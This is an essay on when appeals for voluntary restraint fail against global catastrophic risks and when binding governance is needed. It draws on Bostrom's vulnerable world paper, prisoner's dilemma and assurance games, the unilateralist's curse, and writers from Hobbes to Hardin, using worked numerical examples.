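# Voluntary Restraint and Coordination Problems: When Calls for Caution Fail and What Global Governance Could Add

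## Private gain and shared risk

Voluntary restraint means that a person, company or state forgoes a profitable action because it might harm others. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have long asked when such restraint lasts without enforcement, usually in cases such as overgrazing, overfishing and air pollution. The question is harder when the possible harm is a global catastrophe, such as a pandemic that starts in a laboratory. No government has authority over the states that would have to hold back, and a catastrophe of that size leaves little chance to learn from the mistake.

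*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is mainly about whether some future technology could devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance grow much stronger. Bostrom calls greater caution "a weak and limited strategy" and explains why in one kind of case in note 40. When someone takes more risk than they should because they collect the profit or prestige while the danger falls on the world, urging them to be careful "may not be very effective". The solution "may require" more global governance capacity, meaning the ability to get states and other powerful actors to keep a common rule even when they have strong reasons to break it.

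Bostrom claims only that appeals for caution may fail, not that they always do. His claim covers risks that people run because their incentives favor it, and leaves aside people who want the disaster or have miscalculated. The note begins by doubting that more caution in general would be good, and argues for it only in situations with extreme global downsides. The main text allows that one careful actor could make a difference if a technology hides an unknown danger and that actor is the pivotal one, as long as less careful people do not rush in afterward.

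Exhortation is an appeal to hold back that changes no one's rewards or penalties. A scientist who signs an open letter asking colleagues to pause is exhorting them; a funder who withdraws grants from those who carry on is doing something else. The private benefit is whatever the risk-taker alone gains, such as profit, priority for a discovery, prestige or military advantage. And a global risk externality is a chance of worldwide harm that one party creates and that falls mostly on others who never agreed to it. ("Externality" is the economists' word for a cost or benefit that lands on someone outside the decision.)

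Economic theory predicts that people who do not carry the risks of their decisions will take more risk than is good for society, as Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) note in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*. They discuss experiments from 2012 that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between mammals. Supporters expected better surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared that an accident could start a pandemic, whose victims might live in any country. In a smaller accident in 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped through badly maintained drains at Pirbright in England. The government paid for the slaughter of livestock, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any specific party had been negligent.

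### One hundred parties

In a simple example, there are 100 equal parties, which could be laboratories, firms or states. Each can perform an act that brings it a gain of 10 but adds a 1% chance of a disaster. The disaster would cause a loss of 10,000, shared equally by all 100 parties.

Suppose an act gains one party 10 but carries a 1% chance of a loss of 10,000, shared equally among 100 parties. The expected loss is 100, but the acting party's share is only 1. It weighs that against its gain of 10, and acts. The other 99 parties gain nothing and have a combined expected loss of 99.

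Every other party can make the same calculation. If all 100 act and the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the chance of disaster is about 63%. Each party gains 10 but expects to lose about 63.

Let *b* be the private benefit, *p* the added chance of disaster, *L* the total loss and *N* the number of parties who share the loss equally.

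- The act pays its doer when *b* > *pL/N*.
- The act is harmful overall when *b* < *pL*.

The problem arises when the benefit falls between those two thresholds, which in the example means between 1 and 100. With a single party (*N* = 1), the thresholds coincide and the problem disappears, because that party bears all of the risk it takes. As *N* grows, the lower threshold falls towards zero, so when a risk is spread over the whole world, almost any private benefit is enough to tempt a party to take it.

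Seeing the others act does not make a party more careful either, because the disaster can happen only once, so each further act adds less to the risk. When the other 99 all act, one more act raises the chance of disaster by about 0.37 percentage points instead of 1. The expected loss from that act is 0.37 for the party that takes it and 37 for the whole group, compared with a gain of 10.

This result depends largely on the risks being independent. If all the acts instead shared one hidden danger, either every one of them would cause the disaster or none would. An experiment whose safety depends on an unknown law of physics might carry this kind of risk. The chance of disaster would then stay at 1% however many parties acted, each party would gain 10 for an expected loss of 1, and the group would be better off if everyone went ahead. The earlier example describes dangers that accumulate, such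 as accidents in separate laboratories.

Calls for caution don't change *b*, *p*, *L* or *N*, but they might change how much the doer cares about other people's losses. Someone who counts a stranger's loss at one eleventh of their own sees a total loss of 1 plus 99/11, or 10. This equals the private benefit, so they are indifferent between acting and holding back. Anyone who cares more than that holds back, if nobody else is acting. That requires only modest concern for others, but the concern required rises with the private benefit. For a benefit of 50, the doer would have to count strangers' losses at almost half their own.

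Bostrom makes a similar point by imagining an act that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half the world. If so, even doubling people's altruism, so that it took 2% to tempt them, would prevent the calamity only when the saving fell between 1% and 2%. The guess rests on weak evidence, namely how little most people give to global charity, and Bostrom concedes in another note that people may sacrifice a good deal more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do good. But even if the threshold were different, a campaign for altruism would prevent the calamity only in cases near that threshold.

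### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Whether an appeal for restraint can succeed depends heavily on what each party would want to do if the others complied. Game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike to an outsider.

In a two-party version of the group, A and B can each gain 10 by acting. Each act causes an expected loss of 6 for each party, or 12 in total. The table lists A's result first and B's second.

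| | B holds back | B acts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| **A acts** | 4, −6 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A does better by acting (4 against 0). If B acts, A still does better by acting (−2 against −6). B reasons the same way, so both act and get −2, though both would have preferred the 0 they would get by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse than if neither had defected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) orders the four results as temptation, reward, punishment and "sucker" payoff, here 4 > 0 > −2 > −6. It also notes that the argument for defecting requires only that each player know their own payoffs. A can trust B completely and still do better by acting, so reassurance about B's intentions does not help.

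The 100 parties are in a prisoner's dilemma with more players, and the larger group brings out free-riding, which is enjoying the restraint of others without practising it. If 99 parties hold back and one acts, that party gains a net 9 and each of the others loses 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who described this pattern in 1916. When everyone but one person refrains from some act, he wrote, the community loses very little, and the one who acts gains far more than their own part of that loss. Bostrom expects states to free-ride in the same way by leaving costly emission cuts to others. If the same incentive leads all 100 parties to act, the damage is complete and none of them is free-riding any longer, because there is no restraint left to enjoy.

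Restraint can look even worse in a race. Bostrom gives the example of a leading developer of superintelligent AI who must either launch a system before it is safe or give up the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. In the 100-party example, a party that holds back at least removes its own contribution to the danger, but a developer who drops out of a race may only hand the decision to someone more reckless.

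Now change the payoffs so that neither party gains by acting when the other holds back:

| | B holds back | B acts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A acts** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is an assurance game, also known as the stag hunt. Each party prefers to hold back if the other does, but to act if the other acts. Both holding back is stable, since a party that acts alone lowers its own payoff from 4 to 3. Both acting is also stable. Holding back is better for A on average only if A thinks B is more than 75% likely to hold back too. If A thinks the odds are even, acting is worth 3 and holding back only 2, so both parties may act even though each would prefer that both hold back.

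This confidence is harder to achieve in larger groups. The economist Amartya Sen drew the same distinction for many players in 1967, and Hammond's *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (2008) restates it. In Sen's "isolation paradox", defecting is always better, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the "assurance problem", holding back is best only when every other player holds back. If each of 99 other players has an independent 99% chance of complying, the chance that all of them do is about 37%.

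Hammond remarks that a utilitarian should want to turn isolation paradoxes into assurance problems, and considers doing so by changing what people care about. In the 100-party example, this could work if every party had a moderate concern for the rest, counting a stranger's loss at 15% of its own. When nobody else acts, a party would then perceive the harm from acting as nearly 16 and hold back. Each further act adds less danger as more parties act, so once 46 others are acting, the perceived harm falls below 10 and the party joins in. Such a group could settle at full restraint or at none, depending on what the parties expect of each other.

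Bostrom's doubt about exhortation is strongest in a prisoner's dilemma among parties who care little for outsiders. In an assurance game, a public appeal may work without changing any reward or penalty, because it can persuade each party that the others will comply. Exhortation can use only one of the three broad remedies listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free-riding, which is to change what people prefer, including how far they trust each other. The other two are to remove the tempting option and to change what follows from taking it.

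### When one party endangers the rest

Both games assume that everyone can do the dangerous thing, but often only one party can. Suppose that just one of the 100 has the means to act, with the same gain and the same risk. If it acts, it comes out 9 ahead, while the other 99 each expect to lose 1. If it holds back, it gives up 9 and gets nothing in return, since the others have no dangerous act to renounce. This is a one-sided externality. Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, the party that acts is no worse off than it would be if everyone held back.

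Climate change can be a mutual dilemma or a one-sided harm, depending on who counts as a party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a free-rider problem among nations that persist through time, because all of them will eventually be worse off than if all had cut emissions. Among individuals, the entry says, it is not even a collective action problem but "worse than that", because the old and rich of today pass most of the harm to younger and future poor people, who cannot retaliate.

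People use "coordination problem" for both mutual dilemmas and one-way harms, which causes some confusion. In the strict sense, a coordination problem comes from missing information, as when two friends whose interests don't conflict agree to meet at the cathedral and go to different ones. Bostrom uses the phrase far more widely. Roughly, he calls a disaster a coordination failure if the key actors would not have gone ahead had they been adequately coordinated, and bad luck if they still would have. In one mutual dilemma he imagines, the builders of the first atomic bomb find a 1% chance that a test would ignite the atmosphere and wish for ten more years of study, but perhaps test anyway for fear of a German bomb. He also counts science funders who spend public money on riskier physics than the public would choose, although in that case the harm runs only from the funders to the public.

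Mutual dilemmas and one-sided externalities can both be defined as cases where parties acting separately reach a result that a binding common rule would improve on. The rule leaves every party better off in a mutual dilemma, but with a one-sided externality it raises total welfare while the party causing the externality loses out unless it is compensated. Note 40 describes a single risk-taker with a private benefit, which fits the one-sided case at least as well as the prisoner's dilemma.

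Mutual dilemmas and one-way harms can call for different remedies. In a mutual dilemma, the parties can trade restraint. If all 100 promise to hold back, each gives up 10 but avoids an expected loss of 63. Each could still gain 9 by cheating, but the others can threaten to resume if it does. A downstream country cannot make that threat against an upstream country that pollutes its river. Mitchell and Keilbach (2001), in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, argue that states design their institutions to fit the type of harm. States tend to build narrow arrangements based on reciprocity within a single issue when the harm runs both ways, and broader deals linked to other issues when it runs one way.

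The 99 endangered parties could also pay for restraint. Any total payment between 9 and 99 would leave both sides better off. But each of the 99 would rather the others paid, which is another free-rider problem. Rewarding people for not doing dangerous things also encourages them to threaten to do them.

The remaining options are liability and a ban. A charge equal to the expected harm to others, 99 in the example, would make the party weigh its gain of 10 against a cost of 100 and stop. Liability after the fact is weaker, because a party that owns only 500 can never lose more than 500. A 1% chance of ruin then has an expected cost of only 5, less than the gain of 10, so the party still has reason to act. Lawyers call such a party "judgment-proof". Farquhar and colleagues therefore propose that laboratories doing the riskiest work buy insurance in advance, or pay a charge set by expert assessors,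 so that they face the cost of the risk before deciding whether to proceed. They acknowledge that a global pandemic would cost more than even reinsurers could cover, and that regulators remain essential for the most extreme risks.

Within a country, the state can impose the charge or the ban. Across borders, no supranational authority can compel anyone to take part, and the relevant law is weak, unsettled or absent, as Pearson (2000) observes in *International Environmental Externalities*. The government that hosts a dangerous laboratory could regulate it, but if that government shares in the prestige and the revenue while most of the possible victims live abroad, it has much the same incentives as the laboratory.

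## Telling bad incentives from bad motives and mistakes

Suppose a laboratory makes a dangerous flu virus more contagious, and the risk turns out to have been far too high. There are at least four possible explanations. Someone in the laboratory may have wanted a pandemic. Everyone who assessed the plan may have underestimated the danger. The scientists may have understood the danger but expected credit for the discovery, while other people bore nearly all the risk. Or they may have cared about the public as much as anyone, but were more optimistic than the scientists at ten other laboratories who considered the same experiment and decided against it.

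These are cases of malice, error, bad incentives and differing judgments. A call for caution has very different prospects in each. Bostrom sorts the ways in which a technology could devastate civilisation into four types, which cover the first three explanations:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it make devastation extremely likely. This is malice.
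- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): the technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith. This is error.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up to devastation.

Types 2a and 2b are both problems of incentives, and they involve more ordinary motives than Type-1. Only someone with very unusual values would release a plague if they would suffer greatly for it. But many normal leaders might launch a nuclear strike if they believed the other side was about to launch one, and almost anyone will drive a car. Bostrom's scheme has no separate type for differing judgments, though he mentions them in a note on how a dangerous secret would leak.

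### Two questions that separate the cases

One question is whether the actor would accept a ban that really bound everyone, itself included. This question comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party wants to act but would rather that nobody did. Another question is whether the whole group would still go ahead if it could make a joint decision and keep to it. Bostrom uses this question to define Type-0.

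| Why the actor takes the risk | Would it accept a ban on everyone? | Would a coordinated group go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | No | No |
| Shared error | No, it sees no need for one | Yes |
| Incentives, where all endanger each other | Yes | No |
| Incentives, where one endangers the rest | Only with compensation | No |
| Differing judgments | No, but it might accept a vote | Usually not |

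The answers for malice and for a one-sided externality look alike, but offering a payment to stop would distinguish the two. A laboratory that endangers others for profit would stop if paid enough, while someone who wants the disaster for its own sake probably wouldn't.

The well-meaning optimist opposes a ban because they think the act would do good. But they share everyone else's aim, so they might agree to let the group decide.

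An actor's statements about a ban are weak evidence of its motives, because a state that intends to cheat has good reason to support a ban that others will keep. A state's willingness to accept inspections is more informative.

### When accident and pressure mix

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, realised that a nuclear explosion might set off a thermonuclear reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that the explosion would not do so. The report on the calculations still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed the prediction.

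Nine years later, a different calculation failed. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. The other contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

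In a scenario Bostrom calls "Castle Bravissimo", the atmosphere could catch fire and the scientists had missed this as easily as they missed the lithium. So far this is a case of error, and the fitting remedy is information, such as an independent check of the calculations.

But in the version where the builders know of a 1% risk and fear a German bomb, another check would not be enough, because they have no assurance that Germany would wait too. Bostrom therefore says that this version fits Type-2a, except that devastation is possible rather than certain.

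Bostrom's clearer example of a mistake is a physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter". Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but Bostrom points out that a hidden flaw in their analysis is far more likely than a correct analysis followed by extraordinary bad luck. So the most useful information may come from someone who looks for flaws in the analysis, while a more precise estimate from the same model may add little. Even good risk assessment helps only if somebody acts on it, and it can do harm if it teaches others how to cause the disaster.

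### How far better preferences can help

People who want a catastrophe are the least likely to heed a call for caution. If a technology lets any one person cause a catastrophe, persuading most of these people is not enough to prevent it.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5% or 10%. A simple example shows where figures like these come from. Suppose there are 1,000 such people, and a new technology would devastate civilisation if their number reached an unknown threshold. The threshold could be anywhere from one to 1,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the number of willing people to 500 would then prevent devastation in about 10% of cases. If there were a million willing people, and the threshold could be anywhere up to a million with each tenfold range again equally likely,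 halving their number would prevent devastation in about 5% of cases.

Screening is more promising while a technology is still hard to use, and gives way to policing once almost anyone can use it. If only specialists in certain laboratories can use the technology, closer checks on applicants could keep a destructive person away from it for the first few years. In the United States, institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must assess staff who will have access to them, and federal agencies also vet those staff. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in the present system. It isn't coordinated globally, so a bad actor can look for a country with laxer rules. Its checks also still concentrate on biological materials, although information and technology are increasingly the main concern.

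When bad incentives are the problem, a moderate change in preferences can matter much more. In the 100-party example, a party with modest concern for the others would resist a small gain but not a large one.

Bostrom's example of the act that saves people part of a year's income has the same weakness, since doubling their altruism helps only when the saving is between 1% and 2% of that income. He thinks even doubling it would be hard, because advertisers, religious organisations, social movements and schools already compete to shape what people want.

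The share of cases that fall within this band depends on how large the temptations usually are, which Bostrom does not estimate. If the saving could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of income, with each tenfold range equally likely, about a tenth of cases would fall between 1% and 2%. Reducing a catastrophic risk by that much is worthwhile, but most of the risk would remain. Bostrom also allows for an indirect benefit, since slightly more benevolent people might support stronger institutions even if they were not benevolent enough to resist the temptation themselves.

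He is more hopeful about Type-2a, where the dangerous actors may be two superpowers or a handful of states, because a change in the preferences of even a few of them could help greatly. He imagines a technology that makes a surprise nuclear attack safe for whoever strikes first, for instance by making missile submarines easy to track. The situation would be much less alarming, he writes, if the rivals felt about each other the way Finland and Sweden do.

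This limits the case against appeals for restraint. An appeal to a few governments doesn't have to change human nature, and it could give states that would prefer mutual restraint the assurance each needs. But a change of leadership could undo its effect, while a binding rule would protect each state if the others changed their minds.

### Why good motives can still fail

Incentives can cause trouble even when people are not selfish. Parfit (1984) showed this in *Reasons and Persons* using what philosophers call each-we dilemmas, in which, if each person does what best serves their own aims, everyone's aims fare worse than if nobody had. The aims need not be selfish. It is enough that different people have different ones.

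The blog post *Solving Prisoners Dilemma* (2005) discusses Parfit's example of two parents who cannot communicate. Each can either give their own child a benefit of, say, 1 or enable the other parent to give theirs a benefit of 2. Whatever the other parent does, each parent's own child gets 1 more if that parent puts the child first. But if both parents do this, each child gets only 1, when each would have had 2 if both had helped the other. Neither parent has acted selfishly. Governments that take a global risk for the sake of their own citizens can be in the same position.

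People who share a single aim avoid this trap, but they can still get stuck. Parfit describes two people who both want the best overall outcome but have settled on the third-best. If either acted differently alone, the result would be worse, so they can reach a better outcome only by changing together.

Parfit divides the solutions to such dilemmas into political and psychological ones. Political solutions change the situation, either by making the harmful choice impossible or by attaching rewards and penalties so that the better choice pays. Psychological solutions change people. The most important of these are moral, and he lists four:

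- People might become trustworthy, so that each could promise to hold back on condition that everyone else made the same promise.
- They might become reluctant to free-ride, and do their share if they believed that many others would.
- They might do only what they could rationally will everyone to do, as Kant recommended.
- They might become altruistic enough to hold back for the sake of others.

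Exhortation is an attempt at a moral solution, while the governance Bostrom has in mind is a political one. Parfit thinks moral solutions are often the best and sometimes the only ones. They need no enforcement, so they work where enforcement would be too costly. For example, nobody could run a police force to catch people who fail to help strangers.

Political solutions can also be hard to set up, because they take the work of many people, each of whom would benefit even without helping. So a political solution may never come about unless some people are willing to do their share for moral reasons. Parfit adds that a solution may be hard to reach without a world government, and gives the spread of nuclear weapons as an example.

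These points count against treating exhortation and governance as rivals. Somebody has to want a common rule before there can be one. But Parfit's moral solutions suit some dangers much better than others. He says a dilemma is partly solved if most people make the altruistic choice. Overfishing fits this description, because the fish may recover if most boats stay in port. If any one of 100 laboratories could release a pathogen, however, restraint by most of them is not a partial solution, because even if 90 hold back, the other ten can still cause the whole disaster.

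### "If I don't, someone else will"

Even a scientist who cares about the public may decide that refusing a weapons job is pointless. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, Glover (2003) considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that another candidate would otherwise take the job.

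Glover, a British philosopher, separates this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He answers that claim with a story about 100 armed bandits and 100 villagers, each of whom has a plate of 100 beans. On the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. The bandits then develop scruples, so on the second raid each takes one bean from every plate, which is too little for anyone to notice. The villagers still lose their lunches. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, we should count each person as causing a fraction of it, even if nobody could notice that fraction.

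*Making No Difference* (2019), a set of Pomona College course notes on the essay, reports a student's doubt about this. Everyone in Los Angeles pollutes its air, but each person contributes so little that assigning them a share may not show that anyone does wrong. The doubt is fair, since Glover's principle only tells us how to count the harm. But tiny harms to millions of neighbours can add up to a large one, which can easily exceed what the polluter gains.

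The weapons scientist has a stronger excuse, because a refusal might leave the total harm unchanged. Glover thinks asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help much, because a full description of the act would have to include the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. With that fact included, the answer is again that refusing might not change the total harm.

Glover finds more promise in the side effects of refusing. The scientist could do useful research instead. A refusal on principle might make the work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it would let the scientist campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. A campaign of refusal could also benefit from what Glover calls a "spiral", an effect that feeds on itself, as when each person who abandons a currency gives others a reason to abandon it. But he admits that side effects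 will not always settle the matter, since an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may have little influence and a great deal to lose.

Bostrom gives a different answer in note 34. A scientist who joins a project usually brings the discovery forward at least a little, and even a month's delay could matter. Suppose a technology carries a 1% risk of disaster each month until defences against it are ready, and the defences will arrive on a fixed date. Delaying the technology by a month then removes about one percentage point of risk. If the scientist's work makes no difference to the timing, Bostrom says, it wastes time and resources and should stop for that reason.

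The point about timing is good, but the second half of the reply works only against someone who claims to be serving the public. Work that doesn't speed up a discovery may still bring its author a salary, a patent or a prize. This private benefit, which note 40 describes, gives the scientist a reason to continue.

Parfit argues that people can act wrongly together even when none of them makes a difference alone. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, neither has made his death more certain, but both have acted wrongly because together they killed him. The same could be true of two laboratories that would each make a dangerous discovery if the other did not. An appeal to conscience might persuade researchers at one laboratory to stop, but it would not reduce the danger much unless the other laboratory stopped too.

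### When well-meaning people disagree

The last diagnosis requires no private benefit. Suppose that 20 countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air, and that all of them care only about the common good. Nineteen conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits, but one concludes the opposite and goes ahead.

The example comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). The curse is the tendency for a harmful act to happen when any one of many well-meaning parties can do it and their judgments differ. If 20 parties decide independently and each has a 95% chance of holding back, there is only a 36% chance that they all will.

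In the model, an act has a true value *V*, which is negative if the act is harmful. None of the *N* parties knows *V*. Each makes an estimate that equals *V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let *p* be the chance that one party mistakes a harmful act for a good one. The chance that at least one of them does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is −1. A single party then acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With four parties, the chance that someone acts is about 50%, and with 20 it is about 97%. No party is biased, and the average of their estimates would usually be a good guide. But whether anyone acts depends only on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be further above the truth when there are more parties.

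Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Bostrom and colleagues also give the example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century, but in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did it, reportedly expecting that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

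Exhortation suits this problem unusually well, because the parties already want the right outcome. Telling them about the curse changes none of their rewards, yet it gives them a reason to behave differently. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation become less willing to act alone. They suggest three ways to follow it:

- The parties can share their evidence and reasoning. This is not always safe, since the dangerous act may itself be the release of information.
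- Each party can demand a higher estimated value before it acts. If acts are as likely to be good as bad, and their values vary about as much as the errors do, the best threshold rises from zero for one party to 0.54 for two and about 1 for four.
- The parties can defer to the group, for example by holding a majority vote. They may keep their own opinions as long as they respect the result.

With four parties and a true value of −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance that someone acts from about 50% to 9%. It also prevents some beneficial actions, because when the true value is +1, the chance that someone acts falls from nearly 100% to about 94%.

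The obvious objection is that lone dissenters have often done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues raise it, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes the objection more generally, and observes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop someone else.

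Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may be more likely to remember the dissenters who turned out to be right. They also suggest that a vote that included the public might have favoured Ellsberg. And they accept that where people are already too deferential, the curse may have done some good by counteracting that deference. The objection seems strong for leaks and unpopular ideas, which societies can usually survive even when they are mistakes, but it is much weaker for acts that could cause an irreversible global disaster. The historical record can't show that taking such risks tends to turn out well, because a civilisation that suffered such a disaster might have left no one to record it.

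Urging restraint fails here if even one party refuses to defer. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries considering a vote on a geoengineering project, which one of them intends to carry out whatever the result. Deferring to national law doesn't solve this, because the country most optimistic about the project is also the most likely to permit it. The parties then need a rule that binds them all.

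The curse can also prevent such a rule from being adopted. If a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it, one government that honestly misjudges its value can block it. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution by the same mistake. If 20 governments each have an independent 95% chance of approving a treaty that would benefit them all, the chance that all of them approve is again only 36%.

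## The case for enforcement

A vote or a treaty settles a disagreement only if the losing side goes along with it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words." He doubted that people would keep complying unless somebody could punish them for refusing.

Hobbes's argument holds even if people aren't wicked. He thinks it is rational for everyone to seek peace and to give up as much liberty as others will. But someone who disarms while the rest keep their weapons is open to attack, and nobody has a duty to disarm alone. The situation resembles an assurance game, in which people would hold back if they could count on others to do the same. A sovereign who punishes breaches gives them that confidence. Promises alone can't, because, as Hobbes writes in *Part I* of the book, nothing is easier to break than a man's word, and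 promises get their strength from fear of what follows a breach.

In *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, Taylor says that Hobbes in effect considers a prisoner's dilemma that people play only once. In the following century, David Hume allowed for repeated dealings and for the size of the group. Hume thought that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will collapse if he fails to do his part, but that a thousand people could not, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

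Two centuries later, the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) reached a similar conclusion about large groups by a somewhat different argument. It argues that the members of a large group will not voluntarily contribute to something they all want if each of them will enjoy it anyway, even when they agree unanimously on the goal and how to reach it. They need either coercion or a separate reward that goes only to contributors, which the Dictionary of Economics calls a "selective incentive". Olson's best evidence is that no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions, even though states can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and everyone in them needs law and order.

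For many catastrophic risks, an unselfish party has strong reason to hold back, even in a large group. In the 100-party example, a party that holds back spares the others an expected loss of 99. Olson thinks that even unselfish members of a large group would not contribute, because their sacrifice would have no more noticeable effect than a man trying to stop a flood with a pail. He may be right about a farmer who grows less wheat to raise the price for other farmers, but he is wrong about these risks.

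Olson also makes an exception for small groups. If one member gains enough from a common good, it may pay for all of it, though the others then tend to leave that member most of the burden. He suggests this could explain why large countries carry a disproportionate share of the costs of the United Nations and NATO. The exception matters here because some global risks depend on only a handful of states.

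### Hardin's pasture

Olson explains why people fail to contribute. The biologist Garrett Hardin went further and argued that asking them to behave better does harm.

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale but bears only part of the damage from the extra grazing, because that damage is spread across everyone's cattle. Since he gains more than he loses, he keeps adding animals. Every other herdsman does the same until the pasture is ruined.

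The herdsman makes the same calculation as each party in the 100-party example, except that the harm is certain rather than a small chance of disaster. The group is worse off only if the total damage exceeds the herdsman's gain. Hardin accepts that an open pasture can work reasonably well for centuries, as long as war, poaching and disease keep the numbers down.

The essay was mainly about population growth, and Hardin wanted societies to stop letting each family decide how many children to have. If a government merely asks couples to have fewer, some will comply more readily than others. Those who ignore the appeal will have more children, who will tend to resemble their parents and will make up a larger share of the next generation. Hardin concludes that conscience is self-eliminating, because the people who listen to such appeals will gradually disappear. He took the argument from Charles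 Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, who thought the process might take hundreds of generations. Hardin adds that the argument works just as well if children get their attitudes from upbringing instead of genes, and that it applies to any appeal for restraint to people exploiting a commons.

Hardin also thinks that appeals to conscience do harm in the short run, because they put people in a "double bind" by sending two messages. The open message is that others will condemn a person as irresponsible if he refuses. The unspoken one is that they will privately think him a simpleton if he agrees, for holding back while they do not. Hardin cites a theory that linked double binds to schizophrenia, though he admits that the harm done by anxiety is hard to prove.

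The psychiatry is the weakest part of the essay, and the argument doesn't need it. The unspoken message describes the "sucker" payoff in a prisoner's dilemma, which people have good reason to resent. But an appeal needn't carry that message if it comes with solid evidence that the others are holding back too. Hardin's objection is strong against a private request to someone who can't see what his competitors are doing, but much weaker against a public pledge that everyone can check.

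Hardin instead proposes "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". Nobody tries to prevent bank robbery solely by appealing to the robbers' sense of responsibility. Where the aim is moderation, charging people can be enough. Parking meters and fines let drivers stay as long as they like, but make it increasingly expensive. People don't have to enjoy these rules. Hardin says they grumble about taxes but accept them because voluntary taxes would favour people with no conscience. The rules don't have to be perfectly just either. He complains that critics reject a reform as soon as they find a flaw in it, when they should compare it with the damage done by the existing arrangement.

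Majority rule is harder to apply among states than within a country, where a government can make the minority comply. States have no such government above them, and one that dislikes a treaty can usually stay out.

In a 1969 reply to Hardin, Beryl Crowe doubted that coercion would work even within a country. Hardin had assumed that people share enough values to agree on the coercion, that the state can make it effective, and that officials will go on protecting the commons. Crowe questioned all three assumptions and described how regulators come to serve the industries they regulate. A public outcry leads to the creation of an agency, and the public then loses interest. Organised businesses keep up the pressure until the agency works for them, and eventually it recruits its administrators from their ranks. Hardin had seen part of this problem when he called it a great challenge to keep the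 custodians honest.

In an essay on the website of The Garrett Hardin Society, Hardin later conceded that his biggest mistake was leaving out the word "unmanaged". The tragedy occurs in a commons that nobody manages, and Elinor Ostrom showed that users often manage a commons themselves, without the state or private owners.

### When conscience eliminates itself

Hardin's argument about families does not obviously apply to firms and scientists, because they do not inherit their scruples at birth. But Hardin (1982), in *Discriminating Altruisms*, argues that selection needs no genetic differences, since a custom that helped its followers to compete would persist even if foster parents raised every child. His later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, describes a faster kind of selection that works by imitation. One "nonangel" gets ahead by taking more than a fair share,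 and some of the angels notice that they are losing out and stop behaving like angels.

Scruples disappear in this way only if they make parties less likely to survive, grow or be copied, and if newcomers resemble the winners. How long this takes depends on the size of the advantage and the length of each round of competition. Suppose nine parties in ten are scrupulous, and the unscrupulous grow by 5% more in every round. The proportions reverse after about 90 rounds. If a round is a human generation, that is more than two thousand years, which is too slow to matter to any policy. If a round is a year and the advantage is 50%, the reversal takes about eleven years.

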